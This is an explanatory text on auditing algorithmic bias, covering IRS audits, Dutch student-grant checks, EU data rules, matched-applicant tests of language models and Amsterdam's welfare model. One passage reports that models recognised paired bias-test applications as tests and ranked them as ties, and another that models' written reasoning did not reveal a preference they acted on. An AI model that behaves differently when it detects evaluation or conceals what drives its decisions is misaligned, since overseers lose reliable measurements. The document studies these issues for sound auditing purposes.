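The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of them. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group (an area of typically 600 to 3,000 residents) to estimate the chance that the taxpayer was Black.

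Using these chances as weights, the researchers found that the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, a ratio of 2.9. They also fitted a straight line relating audit rates to the chance of being Black. Comparing the line's values at 100 and 0 percent gave a ratio of 4.7.

The true ratio doesn't have to lie between two such estimates, so the researchers checked them against voter records from North Carolina, where about 2.5 million taxpayers had a matching record. Among people with the same estimated chance of being Black, those who were Black were audited more often, so the weights understated the gap. Among people of the same race, audits became more common as that estimated chance rose, so the line overstated it. These patterns make 2.9 and 4.7 credible lower and upper limits. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

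#### The cause

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues took the credit claimants from nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, whose returns the IRS had checked almost line by line. They then simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, keeping the overall audit rate the same.

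| Claimants selected by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants looks for credits that people weren't entitled to. Many of these errors involve children, because only certain relatives who live with a child can claim the credit for that child. Auditors found this kind of error for an estimated 27 percent of Black claimants and 16 percent of others. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black.

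The problem therefore resembles the one in the health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness. Gilman gave a different explanation, that the IRS predicts whether people under-report rather than how much. The deciding factor in the simulations was whether the rule counted only credits or all unpaid tax.

The IRS has a practical reason to concentrate on credits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. However, the average audit in the simulations found $10,164 in errors when the model predicted all unpaid tax, and $5,952 when it predicted only wrongly claimed credits. The extra cost looks small beside the extra tax, although the IRS may not have enough trained examiners to switch quickly.

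#### The response

Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, acknowledged in May 2023 that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He promised the IRS would use inferred race only to study past audits and never to select taxpayers for audit. In September, Werfel (2023) told Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings. He announced far fewer audits of tax credits, a change in how the risk score used information about where children live, and trials of two other selection methods.

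The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers. It estimated that Black taxpayers made up 26 percent of the claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20 percent of all claimants, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). The subcommittee could not verify that preparers had contributed to the gap. Preparers can't explain most of it, because even if the IRS had audited only randomly chosen clients of high-risk preparers, it would have audited Black claimants about 1.4 times as often as others. It actually audited them nearly three times as often.

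Missing data is a more plausible contributor. The IRS checks children's parentage in government records, which more often lack the father's social-security number if he is Black or Hispanic. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, the agency believes this raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers. The inspector general confirmed that the IRS had greatly reduced audits of the credit, but found that it had set no measurable goals for narrowing the racial gap. The advisory subcommittee wanted the IRS to collect data on race. The agency would then not need to infer race, but taxpayers would have to trust it with the information.

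### Student-grant checks in the Netherlands

The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, gave students higher risk scores if they lived near their parents. Journalists began to suspect discrimination after asking 32 lawyers about students DUO had accused of lying about where they lived. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 97 percent involved students from ethnic minorities, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). The figure justified an investigation, but it doesn't measure how often DUO checked each group, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others DUO checked.

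The consultancy PwC concluded in March 2024 that DUO had indirectly discriminated, and the government apologised. One reason for the discrimination was that students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that until then investigators had relied on surnames and estimates to work out students' backgrounds.

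In May 2024 the national statistics office gave better data to DUO and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that DUO had asked to investigate. The data consisted of total counts by migration background for more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022, according to Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*. The auditors never needed to learn any individual student's background. They found that the process as a whole was biased against students with a non-European migration background. Those students received more home visits than others even when their risk scores were low.

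The result for low scores suggests that the formula was not the only cause. Staff chose which of the scored students to visit, and they treated living with a brother or an aunt as a risk although the rules allowed it, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The following invented counts show how an auditor can separate the effect of the formula from the effect of staff decisions without seeing anyone's record.

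| | Migration background | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| High score: visits / students | 50 / 500 (10%) | 20 / 200 (10%) |
| Low score: visits / students | 20 / 500 (4%) | 8 / 800 (1%) |
| All: visits / students | 70 / 1,000 (7%) | 28 / 1,000 (2.8%) |

If staff had visited 1 percent of low scorers in both groups, students with a migration background would have had 55 visits instead of 70. The gap would still have been 2.7 percentage points because of the score. The staff's choices added the other 1.5 points, more than a third of the total gap, which an audit of the formula alone would have missed.

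Totals don't show which students would not have been visited under a fair process, so they help little in deciding who should receive the compensation the government announced. In November 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority found that DUO had also broken data-protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

### The European permission to use sensitive data

The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Its preamble gives the example of risk scores for public permits, which can keep certain groups from getting services.

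*Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets strict conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The organisation must show that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The article doesn't require the organisations it newly covers to test for bias.

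Two of these conditions could complicate an audit. An outside auditor may count as another party, in which case the organisation would have to run the tests itself and share only the results. If anonymous totals are enough to measure a gap, as they were for DUO, the organisation may have no right to collect individual data for that purpose. Correcting a model is more likely to require individual records. The permission also covers only AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes programs that follow rules written entirely by people, so it may not cover a simple formula like DUO's.

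Before the change, the EU's data-protection bodies asked lawmakers to keep the strict necessity requirement, define the scope clearly and include robust safeguards, National Law Review reports. The final text requires strict necessity. The main danger is that an organisation will use the data for something else, such as the fraud searches in which Dutch tax officials used nationality.

Inferring ethnicity carries the same danger, because a file of everyone's probable ethnicity can be misused in the same way. The file is also wrong about some people. Whichever method an organisation chooses, it should keep the results away from the staff who make decisions.

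### Giving the auditor only totals

The DUO audit depended on a statistics office that already held the data and that both sides could trust. With cryptography, an agency and an auditor can calculate totals without such an office. Suppose an online survey codes each person's answer as 1 for minority and 0 for majority. The person's device splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 5,213 and −5,212 for a 1. It sends the first number to the agency and the second to the auditor. With suitably chosen random numbers, neither can work out the answer alone.

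The agency then tells the auditor which case numbers it flagged. Each side adds up its own numbers for those cases, and the two sums together give the number of minority people flagged. Repeating this for everyone who answered gives the number of minority respondents, and the auditor can then calculate the share flagged in each group. The method protects privacy but does not make the survey representative, because people who don't answer are still missing.

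Totals can also reveal a person's ethnicity if the agency and the auditor calculate a total for a single case, or compare totals for two groups that differ by one person. The usual protections are a minimum group size and a small random change to each total. A change of up to 5 hardly affects a count of 70 in 1,000, but it makes a count of 3 in 10 useless. Small minorities and combinations of traits are therefore the hardest to audit this way.

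An auditor who receives only totals can't break them down differently later, so the request should list every breakdown the audit needs, including by score level, staff decision and result of the check.

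## Testing a closed system with matched applicants

If an organisation refuses to release its program, an auditor can still run a matched-applicant test, which is in effect a flip test without the code. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of race or sex, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. The auditor invents the applicants, so nobody has to record or guess a real person's race. The method suits commercial screening software, such as the Workday products now at issue in a US lawsuit, because outsiders can rarely inspect it.

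Researchers first used matched applicants to test human decision-makers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traces such tests back at least fifty years and cites a 1979 US study of racial discrimination in housing. In the best-known hiring test, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with typically white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. In a later test, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

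### Running the test

1. Choose one decision the system really makes, and copy the owner's instructions and settings as closely as possible. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no gap in several language models until they added details such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.
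2. Write many realistic cases, mostly of people near the threshold. A hopeless applicant gets a rejection under any name.
3. Choose the signal and check that the system picks it up. A name is subtle, a word such as "Black" is explicit, and an address also signals income. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models they tested to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers mostly matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time.
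4. Give each group's names to every case equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe how one of their own checks went wrong because Black names had landed on weaker applications. An apparent penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.
5. Randomise the order. When the same researchers asked models to rank four applicants, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, whoever it was.
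6. Send some applications twice without changing anything, to measure how often the answer changes by itself.
7. Before looking at the results, write down the main comparison and the smallest gap that would matter.

Planting a known bias in some of the results also helps, because it shows whether the analysis can find it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disadvantage of 0.5 places, and their analysis estimated it at 0.48. When they planted 0.05, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

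### The statistics of pairs

If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white applicant gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black applicant does, and n the number of all pairs. Then

```
gap = (b − c) / n
χ²  = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)
```

The second formula is McNemar's test, which measures whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If both directions were equally likely, the value would exceed 3.84 in about 5 percent of tests.

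Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models whether to invite applicants to a telephone interview, using 24,024 pairs for each model. The table shows the formulas applied to four of these models.

| Model | Only the white applicant invited (b) | Only the Black applicant invited (c) | Gap in percentage points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for white names | 185.6 |
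| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 143.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | 0.37 for Black names | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7 percent. These differences favoured white and Black names almost equally often, so reporting only the 7 percent would suggest more bias than the results establish. The differences could be random, or the model could favour white names for some jobs and Black names for others. Comparing the 7 percent with how often the model changes its answer when given an identical application would help to distinguish these explanations. Identical inputs can often produce different decisions. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical system that changed its decision in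 8.7 percent of identical repeats, and in 17.9 percent when the decision concerned controlled drugs.

Gemini's result just exceeds the limit of 3.84. But with 14 models, an average of 0.7 would exceed it by chance even if none were biased. The usual correction divides the 5 percent significance level by 14, which raises the limit to about 8.5, and Gemini's result falls below that.

To plan a test, the auditor needs the smallest gap worth finding, d, and the expected share of pairs with different answers, q. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of q / n. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the 5 percent level, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, so

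```
n = 7.84 × q / d²
```

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 6% get different answers | Pairs needed if 12% do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 1 percentage point | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 18,800 | 37,600 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many applicants, but an auditor who matches them in pairs needs far fewer. If the system approves half of all applicants, an auditor comparing two unrelated groups would need about 39,200 people in each to detect a gap of one percentage point.

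These figures assume the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job advertisement, and if all four always gave the same result, the 24,024 pairs would provide only as much information as 6,006 independent pairs. They therefore repeated the analysis by resampling whole advertisements, and their main results held. Similarly, running six cases a thousand times each gives precise results only for those six cases.

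For a numerical score, the auditor averages the differences within pairs. The smallest gap the test can reliably detect is again 2.8 times the standard error. In the hiring ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, the standard error was 0.023 points, so the test could reliably detect a gap of 0.064 points. To report no important bias, the auditor also has to show that the margin of error excludes any gap large enough to matter.

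### Two early résumé studies

Two 2024 studies of language models and job applications reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar texts are. They put different names on 554 résumés, ranked them by similarity to job descriptions and selected the top 10 percent. White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

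Gaebler and colleagues instead tested chat models. They made eight versions of each application from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and asked eight models to rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white candidates.

The two headline results measure different things. The 85.1 percent is the share of tests that found a statistically significant preference, but it doesn't show how strong the preference was. With over three million comparisons, even a small preference can be statistically significant.

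The choice of names mattered even more. Wilson and Caliskan first used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9 percent of the tests and white names in 22.2 percent. At least part of the original result was therefore due to how common the names were. Scoring common names higher would still disadvantage real Black applicants, whose names are rarer on average, so the first test is better for predicting what would happen to them, while the test with equally common names is better for finding out whether the models respond to race itself.

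Training probably explains some of the rest. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The advantage for female and Black candidates grew about fivefold. Embedding models are further trained mainly to match texts, so they may not shift in this way. But the ten models slightly favoured women and Black candidates even before post-training, so its absence can't explain a preference for white names. The same study found that chat models selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than other candidates, which an audit of race and sex alone would miss.

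### Results on newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2024. After correction for multiple tests, seven favoured Black names and none favoured white names. They describe this as a reversal since 2023. However, their only model from 2023 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in the Texas study a version of GPT-3.5 rated Black candidates higher than white ones, so the task seems to matter as much as the model's age.

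The wording of a job advertisement can also change the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led models to favour candidates who were not white, while language about cultural fit led models to penalise them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result from one advertisement holds for others.

Two studies from autumn 2026 found little or no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or sex showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the data ruled out an advantage of more than 0.084.

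Young and Matthews gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, with race and sex either stated or signalled by a name. Doctors in the United States undertreat pain in minority patients, so a model trained on medical text might do the same. In the larger of their two experiments, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and any difference in rated pain was smaller than one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids is much weaker, because their first experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity, with the same white man receiving the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6 to 93 percent of answers.

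### Teams of models in an emergency department

Some medical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether bias cancels out too. They changed one word in the records of 120 real emergency patients, so that "a 47-year-old White male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". Five copies of a model each rated how urgently the patient needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each copy then read some or all of the others' answers and revised its own twice, and a final step used the revised answers to make the decision.

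The researchers ran each combination of five models and four communication patterns three times, for a total of 60 runs. In 57 runs, the team rated the Black versions as more urgent on average. In the other three, the average ratings were equal. In one case of fever after a medical procedure, three of the five copies initially rated the Black version one level more urgent than the white version. The other two then joined them, so the team's decision on each version was unanimous, and the Black version was still rated one level more urgent.

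The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 levels, depending on the combination. Across about 7,200 pairs of decisions, the Black version was rated more urgent in 438 and the white version in 121, while the rest were equal. The 57 runs are not independent, because they all used the same 120 patients. Some combinations would also be weak evidence on their own. The smallest gap came from 20 pairs in one direction and 13 in the other, which gives a McNemar's test statistic of 1.1. The consistency across five separately developed models is stronger evidence.

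#### Does faster care count as harm?

Wang and colleagues regard an extra-urgent rating as harm, although it rarely hurts the patient who gets it and might seem to offset the worse care that Black patients receive elsewhere. They argue that emergency departments have limited staff, unnecessary tests carry risks, and care should depend on what is wrong with the patient. Their accuracy figures also show that when every copy could read all the others' answers, the teams of all five models rated patients as too low a priority more often than too high. Rating a patient too low is the more dangerous mistake, and lower ratings for white patients make it slightly more likely for them. The effect is small, a net change of about 4 in 100 decisions, but a hospital could not defend it medically when the records are otherwise identical. It also would not specifically help the Black patients whom human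 staff undertreat.

The comparison doesn't show whether the word "Black" raised the urgency or the word "White" lowered it. The researchers also prepared a version of each record that doesn't mention race, and comparing the other two versions with it would answer the question.

#### Which checks missed the gap

A matched test of a single model would have found the racial gap. Before any discussion, Llama gave different answers to the two versions in 110 pairs, and it rated the Black version more urgent in 99 of them. The checks that missed the gap looked at one version of a patient at a time, and each decision looked reasonable on its own. Accuracy was almost the same for both versions. In a further experiment, the models also explained their decisions. The researchers searched the 1,983 explanations from cases in which the two decisions differed and found no words about race or ethnicity.

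A single-model test could not have predicted the size of the gap, which grew during discussion in 12 of the 20 combinations and shrank in most of the others. The researchers also report a sex gap that appeared only during discussion. In ten cases, one model's recommendations for scans shifted, each time towards men. This is weak evidence, because the researchers selected those cases for having shifted and the final decisions showed no sex gap. Even so, an auditor should send matched patients through the complete system that the hospital will use.

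The results don't necessarily conflict with the studies that found no difference. Vohra and Ravikiran could have detected a gap of 0.03 points in triage ratings, but they used names, different models and only 12 basic cases. Stating a patient's race may affect a model more than a name does. The pain study could have missed a difference of 0.05 points.

### Limits of matched tests

Names can suggest age and class as well as race, because they go in and out of fashion and some are more common among richer families. A gap between "Greg" and "Jamal" could reflect either of these or, as in Wilson and Caliskan's study, how common the names are. Auditors can reduce the problem by using many names per group, stating the applicant's age, and leaving out one name at a time to see whether the gap depends on it. They can also compare typically white names from different social classes. If the gap between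 those is as large as the gap between races, class may be the cause.

Models may also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models requests they had answered earlier and asked what each was for. The models described 89 percent of the sets of applications that differed only in name as tests of bias, and they had ranked every such set as a tie. But they gave the same description to 89 percent of the sets that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the cue was probably the identical text. The figure fell to 2 percent when the applications also differed in quality, and to zero for single applications. The auditor should therefore send the two applications in a pair in separate requests, or hide them among other applications.

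Like any flip test, a matched test misses proxies, so a program that deletes names before scoring will pass a test based on names. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and sex quite accurately from applications without names, pronouns or colleges. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports similar results for Australian résumés but points out that being able to infer a group doesn't prove that the inference affects hiring. Karvonen and Marks tested for such an effect by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white colleges of similar standing, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this preference.

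## Repairing a biased score and testing it again

An organisation that finds an unjustified gap between groups can repair the score or stop using it. A repair can create new gaps, so the auditor has to test the new version as thoroughly as the old one. Amsterdam repaired a welfare model that had wrongly flagged too many migrants, but in live use the repaired model wrongly flagged non-migrants at a higher rate than migrants.

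### The options

| Option | What it can repair | Main cost | Where it uses the protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an input | A protected attribute or proxy in the score | Lost accuracy if the input was useful | Only in testing |
| Change the label | A model that predicts the wrong outcome | New data and a new model | Only in testing |
| Reweight past cases | Records that make one group look riskier than it is | Lost accuracy if the difference was real | In calculating the weights |
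| Constrain training | A gap in one chosen measure | Lost accuracy, and often larger gaps in other measures | In training |
| Adjust thresholds | A gap in one chosen measure, without retraining | More missed cases or more needless checks | In each decision, if groups get different thresholds |
| Choose an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | A gap the task doesn't require | Time spent training and comparing models | In comparing finished models |
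| Stop using the score | Any harm the score causes | Its benefits, and whatever bias the replacement has | Nowhere |

In earlier examples of the first two options, removing the district from a model's inputs achieved little while the model could still use the landlord, and predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected for care.

Constrained training adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

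```
loss = prediction error + k × gap between groups
```

With k at zero, this is ordinary training. As k rises, the gap shrinks but the model makes more errors. The developer has to choose which gap to penalise, and when base rates differ, closing one usually widens another.

Separate thresholds for each group are the most precise repair and the hardest to defend, because they discriminate directly. If an agency flags group A from a score of 0.5 and group B from 0.6, a person who scores 0.55 gets a visit only if they belong to group A. Reweighting and constrained training use the attribute only before the program scores anyone, so the finished program can pass a flip test.

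People disagree about whether that makes them lawful. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test their models. Many lenders avoid using race at any stage of building a model because they fear it would count as disparate treatment. The researchers disagree with that reading of the law. Putting race into the score is riskier still, and it doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that one lender's loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than its other loans, which suggests that its model underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race would correct the error, but it would violate fair lending law and presumably make those borrowers' loans more expensive.

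An organisation that stops using a score still has past decisions to correct. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes a program in Idaho that set care budgets for people with disabilities. After a court found the program unconstitutional, a settlement let people whose budgets it had cut keep their original budgets.

### Reweighting past cases

Suppose an agency has records of 200 past checks, 100 on people from a minority and 100 on people from the majority. Investigators recorded a wrong payment in 60 of the minority cases and 30 of the majority cases. The agency believes the difference arose because investigators searched minority files more thoroughly.

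Reweighting makes some cases count for more in training and others for less, so that wrong payments are equally common in both groups. Overall, 90 of the 200 cases (45 percent) had a wrong payment, so each group of 100 should have 45. A case's weight is the number of cases with the same outcome that its group should have, divided by the number it actually has.

| Past cases | Actual number | Number needed | Weight |
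|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, wrong payment | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Minority, correct payment | 40 | 55 | 1.38 |
| Majority, wrong payment | 30 | 45 | 1.50 |
| Majority, correct payment | 70 | 55 | 0.79 |

A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to treat a typical minority address or household as a sign of error. But if wrong payments really were twice as common in the minority, the weights would distort the training data, and the model would miss more errors in the minority and send more investigators to majority households needlessly. The past records can't show whether the difference is real, so the agency needs to check a random sample of cases before it uses such weights.

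Weights also can't replace missing information. If investigators never worked in South, the records contain no errors from there for a weight to adjust.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Retraining the same type of model on a different random sample can change the gap between groups while barely changing accuracy. Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists, so companies should have to look for one.

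The legal term for such a model is a "less discriminatory alternative". Until July 2026, lenders were expected under federal credit rules to use one if it could reasonably meet the same business need, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Different base rates make a gap unavoidable only for very accurate models, although companies sometimes cite them as a reason a gap can't be avoided. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 people at fault in the first and 200 in the second. A perfect program flags 10 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Changing 100 decisions, for example by flagging 100 innocent people in the first group, makes the shares equal and leaves the program right about 95 percent of people. A company whose model is 80 percent accurate therefore can't blame the base rates alone. Laufer, Raghavan and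 Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. They add that an accurate model with equal shares may exist in theory even if no one can build it from the available inputs.

They also tested a simple search, training up to 100 versions of a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of records and measured its gap on another. "Utility" here is the detection rate minus a penalty for false positives.

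| Type of model | Reduction in the gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the chosen version really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 4.5 | −0.011 (could be chance) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new samples | 1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | 0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

On a second, much smaller dataset about German borrowers, the gap was tiny to begin with, and the search did not significantly reduce it. The last column matters for judging a company's conduct because a company searching in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Having rejected such a model is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

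#### When to stop searching

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule for such a search, which critics say could go on forever. A company decides how much a smaller gap is worth compared with the cost of training one more model. It stops when the reduction it expects from another model is worth less than that cost. The true expected reduction is unknown, so the method calculates an upper limit for it that holds with, for example, 95 percent confidence.

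The benefit of training another model falls quickly, because a new model helps only if its gap is smaller than that of every earlier one. If the models are independent random draws, the chance that the next one has the smallest gap yet is 1 in 2 after one model and 1 in 61 after 60. In tests on public data about income, employment and mortgages, the gap often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point.

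Training one model cost about $0.00004, too little to justify skipping the search. However, the researchers used only 3,000 records at a time. They expect models trained on a large lender's data to vary less, so retraining would help less. In that case, changing the inputs or the label might help more.

Outsiders face a harder problem, because in US employment cases the person who sues has to prove that a better alternative existed. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models and extrapolating to the size of the disputed one to estimate how small the gap could be at a given level of performance. The claimant still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and the approximate size of the model and its training set. So far the researchers have tested the method only on artificial data.

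#### What lenders do

Most lenders in the interview study used a simpler method, removing one input at a time, retraining the model and checking the gap. This misses groups of proxies that can replace one another, and one engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works. A few companies trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those whose performance was within 1 to 2 percent of the best.

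Other companies accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance drop by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it, yet reject a fairer model for a much smaller drop. Executives, not the fairness team, usually made the final choice. Some companies also kept the results of bias tests from the people who built the models, who then had to fix the bias without seeing those results.

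An auditor should ask for a log of the company's search for a fairer model. The log should list how many models the company trained, what it varied, how much performance it was willing to lose, and who rejected the fairer candidates. The company should accept at least as much performance loss for a fairer model as it normally tolerates when its models become less accurate over time.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

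Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. More than half of the city's investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The model used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. None was a protected attribute, and the city also left out postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and staff then checked whether each one deserved an investigation.

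The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The reporters had the model, and the city ran their tests on the real records and gave them totals.

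#### Which gap to close

The first model produced these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The last row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, and the others suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalise the second row, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. This measure is also practical because it requires outcomes only for people the model flagged.

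The share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which covers only people whose applications were in order. The figures imply that 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of the Dutch ones did not deserve an investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, the city would have met its goal, but the false positive rates would be 37 and 28 percent. Among applicants with nothing wrong, the non-Dutch would still be about 1.3 times as likely as the Dutch to be flagged.

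#### The repair

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

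The city then reweighted the training cases by Western and non-Western nationality, as shown above. On the test data, the share of people wrongly flagged became almost equal for the two groups. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not compared parents with other applicants, and it did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

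Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

#### The pilot

In a 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more often right than theirs.

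In November the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

### Why the repair failed

The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved an investigation but only 7 percent of new applications did, and that the cases were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 among the training cases. Among new applications, the odds are 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.096, or a 9 percent chance. The city would have needed a threshold of 0.94 for that chance to be 56 percent. Lighthouse Reports also considers the threshold too low, and says the city could easily have raised it.

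The reversed gaps are harder to explain. Having fewer applications that deserved an investigation would not have been enough to reverse them. If the false positive rates had stayed at the 37 and 28 percent calculated above, and 7 percent of each group had deserved an investigation, the model would have wrongly flagged 35 percent of non-Dutch and 26 percent of Dutch applicants. The bias would still have been against non-Dutch applicants, so the error rates themselves must have changed.

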